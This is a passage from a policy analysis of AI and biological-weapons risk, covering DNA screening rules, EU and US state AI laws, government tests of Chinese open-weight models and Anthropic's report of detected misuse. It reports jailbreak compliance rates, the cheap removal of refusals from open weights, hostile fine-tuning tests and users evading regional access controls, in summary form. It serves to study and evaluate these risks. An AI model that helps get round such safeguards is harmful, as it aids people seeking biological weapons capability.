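Britain's screening guidance of October 2024 covers more people because it applies to suppliers and users of synthetic DNA whether or not they receive public funding. It asks suppliers to check both the order and the customer, but it has less force because it is voluntary and suppliers that ignore it face no penalty. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act.

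Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that even without a treaty, foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. That seems likely for large exporters, but American rules would have little effect on suppliers that never sell to the United States.

### Laws that reach AI developers

The European Union has the broadest law. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

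A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Companies may sign it or show by other means that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The code names CBRN as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. This risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which would help novices who could not otherwise succeed, and significantly increasing the harm such actors could do, which would help experts make something worse than before. Many company thresholds concentrate on novices. The code also includes accidents, which GovAI has criticised other assessments for neglecting.

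California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals mostly with disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after Anthropic had endorsed it. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces "catastrophic risk", and then follow it. Catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon, if this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to $1 billion in damage.

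SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. This is close to the idea of uplift, but it usefully prevents a company from excusing its model because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion is less clear for troubleshooting, where the advice that fits a particular failed experiment is not public, even though each fact in it may be.

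New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries from a CBRN weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

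| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose models have systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Biological risk covered | Lower barriers to CBRN attacks, or greater harm from them | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Much the same as California |
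| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The fines differ enormously. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is

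€10 billion × 3% = €300 million

for a breach that might cost $1 million in California. The European Commission can also demand information, test a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it from the market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Neither the code nor the state laws set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Each company still chooses its own capability thresholds, as it did under the Seoul commitments. But breaking a published promise can now have legal consequences. If Anthropic stopped applying the safeguards its framework requires for a powerful model, California's attorney general could take it to court. Companies may respond by promising less, because a vague framework is harder to break.

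These laws mostly do not cover biological AI tools. California's law applies to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and the European duties for general-purpose models similarly exclude a tool that only designs proteins. Biden's order set a lower computing threshold for biological models, but neither of these laws does. Developers therefore have the fewest legal duties for the tools most useful to a trained biologist.

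The state laws could also be short-lived. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and some in Congress want a national law to override them. No comparable federal rule binds developers, and the federal government has not published its framework for testing models.

### Controlling materials or controlling models

Supporters of controls on materials argue that an attacker can get advice from many sources but still needs physical material to start from. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. A screening rule also doesn't depend on how much uplift AI provides, which researchers still disagree about after three years.

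Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, then just meeting both goals would mean that

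0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of suppliers would screen and get it right. The share of orders could be higher, because big companies handle more of them. Monrad and colleagues also want policies to avoid revealing which suppliers are weak, and want DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

The economic case for screening looks good but depends on how likely attacks are, which is uncertain. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and expect similar results in the United States. Most of that benefit presumably comes from preventing attacks. If it changed in proportion to their likelihood, it would be 35p if attacks were ten times less likely than the analysis assumed and £35 if they were ten times more likely. Righetti's estimates of how many people would attempt an attack varied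 by more than that.

Hovde and colleagues' stronger argument is that a supplier that screens orders pays for it and risks losing customers to one that does not. Making screening compulsory for all suppliers removes that disadvantage, which helps explain why major American suppliers support it.

The case for regulating models begins with the limits of screening, which applies only when someone tries to obtain material and does not stop anyone who gets it another way. Gronvall called screening necessary but only one measure among many, because scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help against any outbreak.

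AI can also weaken screening itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that AI might design dangerous sequences that current screening tools can't detect. These tools mostly check for similarity to known threats, so a sufficiently new design might not match anything. Supporters of screening therefore have a reason to care about biological AI tools, and NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

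Rules on AI models can reduce the help that models give with planning and troubleshooting, which DNA screening can't do, but only if developers obey the rules and the safeguards work. They don't cover open-weight models from countries without such rules. They also hinder virologists who have no interest in weapons but can't get detailed answers.

Compulsory screening for all customers looks like the better first step, because it works regardless of which model someone uses and most of the industry already accepts it. But screening and model safeguards cover different stages, so a screening law would be a poor reason to drop the safeguards. Controls on the pathogen data used to train biological tools fall somewhere between the two. Lawmakers could also make developers liable for the harm their models cause. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote an appendix to liability.

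### What AI companies asked for

GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), first published on 3 June, called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for synthetic DNA. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates, former officials and leaders of American DNA companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation helped organise the letter.

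The letter acknowledged "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode" as AI improves, a notable admission because some of the signatories sell AI. The law they wanted would mostly bind another industry, but DNA companies also signed, even though they would bear much of the cost. Their support is evidence against the view that AI companies were passing on the cost of a risk that their own products create.

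Anthropic also proposed binding rules for AI developers in a June 2026 policy framework that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems and automated AI research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework would require leading developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A second part covers how society could prepare for biological and cyber threats that AI makes worse.

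The draft bill that followed was less popular with safety advocates. Anthropic circulated it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Critics called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

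The test for blocking a model would be especially hard to meet in biology. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025 without having shown that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. Under the draft bill, the government would have to prove both that a model was dangerous and that the danger was imminent, and the evidence from uplift trials so far would probably not be enough. A high bar is defensible because officials could otherwise block a competitor's or critic's model on a pretext, but a court could check for that without requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe.

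### The bills before Congress

The bills closest to the open letter's request are S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, both bipartisan. According to Congress Docket's unofficial summary, S. 3741 would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes or sells the machines that make it, including resellers. It would close the gap for privately funded customers. Like the White House policy, it applies to sellers and not to AI developers.

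NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass them early in 2027. The Commerce Department would then have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years, and NIST would test the screening systems. A law would be harder to undo than the November policy, which a future president could rewrite.

Other Senate bills deal with AI more directly but would not require a developer to withhold a dangerous model. According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions against using AI to develop CBRN threats. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards for making biological datasets ready for use in AI models. Better data could speed up useful research but may also make biological tools more capable of harm. S. 4363 would have the government consider the risks of engineered biology in its next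 biodefence assessment.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

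## 2025 to 2026: Government tests of Chinese and open-weight models

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI turned on in 2025 depend on the companies keeping their models on their own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses almost all of these safeguards, because it can't see what people ask and its filters are separate programs that nobody else has to run. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but the Commerce Department's 2024 report acknowledged that people can cheaply remove the refusals and that nobody can take the weights back.

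Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counted at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable" systems and called the threat "serious and growing". The US government does not control what these companies release, but anyone can test a model whose weights are public.

Not everyone can easily run a large open-weight model. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 753 gigabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold in memory. A novice would therefore probably use a copy hosted by a company, which could add its own filters. An expert group could more easily rent the hardware and avoid those filters.

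### CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. The table lists five of its assessments, including one it conducted jointly with UK AISI.

| Model | Results published | Main subjects | What it covers on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship | No separate result in the announcement |
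| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Overall ability, cost | General science questions |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Overall ability, cyber, safeguards | General science questions and refusals of sensitive biology questions |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | Cyber | Outside its subject |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | Cyber | Outside its subject |

The first assessment compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement did not say whether any of the requests concerned biology.

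The assessment was also partly promotional. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used it to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but an agency with the job of promoting American AI has an interest in the result. CAISI's next assessment was more even-handed. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

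The headline finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind the leading American models by about eight months. To get this figure, CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best explained all the results, then converted ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of

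10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The eight-month estimate gives equal weight to five fields, only one of which is natural science, so it does not show an eight-month lag in biology. On the two science benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and 90%, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (72% and 91%) and not far below GPT-5.5 (79% and 96%). The gap was much larger in software. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

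CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable overall as GPT-5. OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and applied its strongest biological safeguards to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro may not reach the same threshold, since two models with the same overall score can differ a lot in one subject. But the comparison is a good reason to test whether it does, and CAISI's published evaluation contains no test of biological misuse.

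### GLM-5.2

The only detailed result on biology came in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), finished on 8 July. Z.ai, a Beijing company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, had published the model's weights on 16 June. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

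CAISI asked GLM-5.2, other Chinese models and American models a private set of sensitive biological questions. Another AI model judged whether each answer fully complied with the request. To measure detail, CAISI also counted how many relevant keywords each answer contained. It then repeated the test using publicly known jailbreaks.

GLM-5.2 answered the questions less often than the other Chinese models, but "at a much higher rate" and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI showed the biology results only as charts and did not say how many questions it had asked. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so CAISI considered the model moderately robust to them.

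CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters running, which gave them an advantage over GLM-5.2. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filters, because someone with the weights would run it that way. This is the right comparison for showing what a user can get from each model. But some of the difference may come from the filters, so the comparison can't show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less often than the American companies trained theirs to. The results also don't describe Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not test.

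A larger limitation is that the test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy". A detailed answer could do well on both of CAISI's measures even if it was wrong. In the 2025 laboratory trial, wrong DNA sequences from AI models were one reason people failed. A model that answers a few questions well may therefore be more useful to an attacker than one that answers all of them badly.

CAISI called its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 "a lower bound" because it had tried to get past the model's refusals only by rewording requests. Someone with the weights can also alter the model to remove refusals, and CAISI did not test any version altered this way. Getting answers from GLM-5.2 is therefore probably much easier than CAISI measured. The lower bound applies only to how readily the model answers, not to how dangerous the answers are.

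CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2 includes no test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI reported both what the model could do and what it would refuse for cyberattacks, but only what it would refuse for biology. Refusals matter less than capabilities once the weights are public. CAISI may have tested the model's biological capabilities and kept the results secret, as UK AISI did with its biology findings in 2024, but outsiders cannot know.

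The general science scores offer a weak clue. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. The standard error of the difference is about

√(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points

so a gap of 4.1 points could be chance. On a test of building software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. If skill at troubleshooting biology experiments depends more on scientific knowledge than on the abilities needed for hacking, open-weight models may be closer to the leaders in biology than in cyber. That is a guess, and a direct test would be far better.

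### GLM-5.3 and the turn to cyber

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for about two weeks. Its stated reason was entirely about cyber risk. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, called it the first case they knew of in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, as quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

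CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September, nearly three weeks after the weights became public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it dealt with cyber abilities. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated cyber tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding fits what CAISI had reported about GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3's exploit capabilities, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

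UK AISI and CAISI published test results for one Chinese model, Kimi K3, before its weights were due out. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The joint assessment, published on 23 July, found that Kimi K3 was well below the best American models at cyberattacks but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A week was enough for a limited set of cyber tests. By UK AISI's schedule, it would also be enough for automated biology tests, but not for a human uplift study.

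Testers have begun to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones at cyber tasks, as the Commerce Department recommended in 2024. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for Epoch AI, gives a similar figure using GLM-5.3. Governments have published no equivalent estimate for biology. If the gap there were also about six months, open-weight models would gain the abilities that SecureBio found in GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 around the end of that year.

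### How China assesses the risk

Chinese authorities describe the danger in much the same terms as Western authorities do. In September 2025, a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to acquire the knowledge and ability to make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that open-weight release can spread a model's flaws and make misuse easier. The framework is non-binding guidance and reports no tests of its own.

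The most informative Chinese tests come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross, similar to Google's alert thresholds and critical levels. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and said a firmer conclusion would require detailed threat modelling.

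Anthropic had been in nearly the same position with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier and had strengthened its safeguards in response. Shanghai AI Laboratory could not do that for most of the models it tested because they belonged to other organisations.

Chinese developers publish less about their models. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests, among other protections. The screening protects Z.ai's own service but not copies that other people run.

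Biology had come up in unofficial talks between the United States and China. Brookings' *From Geneva*, a July 2026 discussion that drew on seven years of these talks, mentions shared concerns about biological and cyber risks from AI. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's summary, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the dialogue will cover "risks and benefits" but does not single out biology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel.

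On the day of the summit, Nathan Paxton argued in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that the two leaders should discuss AI and biological weapons because misperception could create a risk. China might see an American effort to shut it out of powerful AI as a threat, and then suspect the United States of wanting biological weapons too. Paxton bases this possibility on how rival states have misread each other before, and has no evidence that it is happening. Tests of Chinese models don't measure this risk and could add to it, particularly when officials announce the results as a victory.

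### OpenAI's test under hostile retraining

The best public attempt to measure what CAISI left out came from a developer. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it further to maximise its ability in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

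Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in biology. gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This is a much better design for an open-weight model than a test of refusals, because it assumes that someone will remove them. But OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, and another team with more time might have got further. A result below o3's is also less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had easily beaten expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Comparisons with other open-weight models can also miss the combined effect of a series of small improvements. OpenAI addresses this problem for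 its High threshold by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights first cite the benefits to scientific research. Researchers can retrain an open model on their own data, study how it works inside, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version, which is seldom possible with a commercial chatbot.

A laboratory can also run an open model without sending confidential data to a company, and a virologist whose questions a commercial model refuses can get answers from one without applying for vetted access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that all users benefit when developers compete to release models that anyone can study, modify and run.

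Open release also allows scrutiny. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai for permission, but it needs American companies' consent to examine their unreleased models.

Critics reply that scrutiny helps most when someone can fix the problems it reveals. When researchers find a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a correction and most users install it, but an attacker with a dangerous model has no reason to switch to a safer one. Testing after release can help officials understand the risk a model poses, but it can't make the copies people have already downloaded less dangerous.

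The balance of benefits to harms from open models is probably worse in biology than in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders find and repair software flaws quickly. Open models can help people develop vaccines too, but a vaccine takes far longer to test and distribute than a software patch.

Restrictions bind only the developers that accept them. If American companies stopped publishing weights, attackers could use Chinese models, and researchers would have fewer suppliers to choose from. This is a strong argument against a purely American ban, but it does little to justify releasing a model without first testing its biological abilities, since a developer can run such tests whatever its competitors do.

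Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one kind of safeguard that might survive open release. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), including researchers at UK AISI, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They found that filtered models resisted extensive retraining on the missing biology and were no worse at unrelated tasks, but could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for one the size of GLM-5.3.

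### Whether biological findings have changed a release

No developer of a general-purpose model seems to have publicly delayed, altered or cancelled an open-weight release because of a biological test result. The closest case is OpenAI, which postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". OpenAI had also filtered some CBRN material out of the training data, but it did this as a precaution before the tests, and the test results supported release.

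The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it released openly in February 2025. It did so because of general concern about misuse, not because a government test had found the model dangerous.

Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes hold back weights over a risk it has measured. A short delay would achieve less in biology. Software companies can repair some flaws in two weeks, but a developer that found a serious biological danger would have to withhold the weights for much longer or retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge.

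## 2026: Secret testing, intelligence warnings and reported misuse

CAISI has published less about unreleased American models than its predecessor did, which issued reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. CAISI's 2026 notices, as NIST lists them, give results for several Chinese models but for no unreleased American ones, although its access to American models grew that year.

### The May agreements

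On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the companies agreed to supply models with few or no safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024. The tests are to focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI oversees, is to evaluate the models. CAISI leads unclassified tests, but several of the taskforce's member agencies work with classified information. That could matter a lot in biology, because some of the best test questions might draw on knowledge of past weapons programmes that company staff are not allowed to see.

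The government did not disclose the terms of the agreements, the benchmarks TRAINS would use, or what it would expect a company to do after a bad result. The main public guide to its methods was CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which included no test of biological misuse.

Biology doesn't seem to have been the reason for the agreements. They came about a month after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit security flaws in widely used software. The White House was also considering an executive order that would require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

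DeepLearning.AI argues in its article that compulsory government tests would slow American developers and might help large companies suppress open-source competitors. It would prefer tests that emerge from the market. The market might produce tests of reliability, which customers care about, but customers have little reason to pay for biological testing, since most people harmed in an attack would never have used the model.

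### An unpublished framework for releases

By September 2026 the Trump administration had an unpublished framework for judging which leading models could be released. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. The government responded with 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

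The released pages show that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. This suggests that the science office is involved, but doesn't establish that it makes the decisions. The framework may have grown out of the executive order that the White House was considering in May, though the released records don't establish a link. They also don't show whether the framework covers biology. It probably does, since CAISI's agreements include biology, but this is only a guess.

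The case for keeping the tests themselves secret is fairly strong. If officials published their questions, developers could train models to pass the tests. An attacker could learn from detailed results which model helps most with each stage of the work. Some questions might also reveal what intelligence agencies know. UK AISI keeps its questions private for similar reasons.

These reasons for secrecy are much weaker when applied to the rules. The government could keep the tests themselves secret but disclose which risks it tests for, who decides, and what happens to a model that does badly. None of this information would help anyone make a weapon.

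Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel on the case, told Marcus that secrecy about terms and criteria is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for mistakes that openness could prevent. Her worry about abuse is plausible because earlier in 2026 the White House had banned Anthropic's model from military use after the company tried to limit what the military could do with it. If officials later delayed an Anthropic model under secret criteria, outsiders could not tell whether they had found a danger or were retaliating against the company.

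Past biological testing supports the second worry. Anthropic's 2025 trial had an upper threshold that no model could have reached, and another research team described an odds ratio as if it were a relative uplift. Outsiders could spot both problems because the numbers were public. Government testers probably make similar errors, which are harder to correct when the results are secret.

In mid-September El-Mallawany expected to agree soon on a schedule for the release of more records.

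The administration did publicise a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed on 6 October. Its aim is to strengthen internal controls on risks including biosecurity. Panjabi (2026) wrote in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that the accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. It leaves companies largely free to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

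A month earlier, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had told the Associated Press that this sort of arrangement puts companies in the uncomfortable position of making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). A secret government framework doesn't solve this problem, because the public can't read or debate its rules.

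### MI5's warning

Security agencies have some evidence of how many people want to make a biological weapon, which tests of models, public or secret, can't determine. In his annual threat update on 13 October 2026, MI5 head Ken McCallum said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons, or even creating new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

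McCallum added that AI's potential to help make such weapons had not yet been realised, as reported in CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but McCallum did not present these as biological plots.

"Not yet realised" could mean that nobody has tried, that a few people tried and found the AI useless, or that the police stopped them early. If nobody has tried, that would suggest very few people want to misuse AI in this way, whereas early police intervention would suggest that more people do and that policing holds them back.

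McCallum also worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could gain abilities from AI if governments failed to put effective guardrails in place. CNN reports this concern directly after the biological warning, though he may also have had other kinds of attack in mind. His concern resembles the novice threat model behind most company thresholds.

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". Know-how, materials, equipment and delivery are still large barriers for everyone else. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports her view alongside McCallum's.

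Lentzos and McCallum may be answering different questions. Lentzos asks who could use the help, while McCallum, who is responsible for stopping attacks, also has to consider who would carry one out. States have reasons for restraint that terrorists lack, such as fear of retaliation. McCallum was not neglecting states in general, since MI5 now devotes more resources to them than it did during the Cold War.

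The results of a September survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, are closer to McCallum's view. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that 70% of the more than 100 national-security experts surveyed thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Because the 70% includes people who only expect the risk to rise, it doesn't show that most of the experts think AI has already raised it.

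McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which already had similar centres for terrorism and threats from states. The new centre draws on experts from UK AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities". McCallum told reporters it would give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments would not each offer their own.

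In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, thought that creating the centre made sense. Her example of the danger was an AI-generated newsreader made by Islamic State supporters, which is propaganda and does not involve biological weapons.

The centre is probably most useful for combining two kinds of evidence that are weak on their own. UK AISI can measure how much a model helps with a task but doesn't know who is attempting it, while MI5 may know that someone is interested in a toxin but can't judge whether a chatbot's advice would work. Together they could attempt the kind of calculation that Righetti had to base largely on guesses.

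Specialists disagree widely about biological risk, however, and some of the disagreement is reasonable. If the centre gives ministers one agreed figure without the range of opinion behind it, they will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

### Five cases at Anthropic

Companies also have evidence about how people use their models, because they can see what users ask. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no AI company had publicly disclosed such a detection before, according to *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026).

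The cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report also covers cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and other harms. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warned that they were not typical of misuse.

The users appear to have been trained scientists. They got around controls that block people in certain regions and tried, in Anthropic's words, to "obfuscate the purpose of their research" (quoted in McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

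Two of the cases involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. In one, a user asked Claude to write a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. An Anthropic classifier flagged the request, and the company blocked it. Barmann reported that the user belonged to a state-sponsored military effort, and that the same people opened new accounts and resumed the research within days.

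Another user was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Barmann places this person in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with McPhillips's report that the users in all five cases had bypassed the regional controls.

Anthropic banned the accounts. It says it used what it learned from every case in the report to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

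Anthropic concluded that "state actors of concern" are associated with significant dual-use research and "routinely evade our access controls". It did not claim that the users intended harm or that an attack was imminent, as EconoTimes noted. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who told The New York Times that nobody had announced a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way". Anthropic said it had erred on the side of caution.

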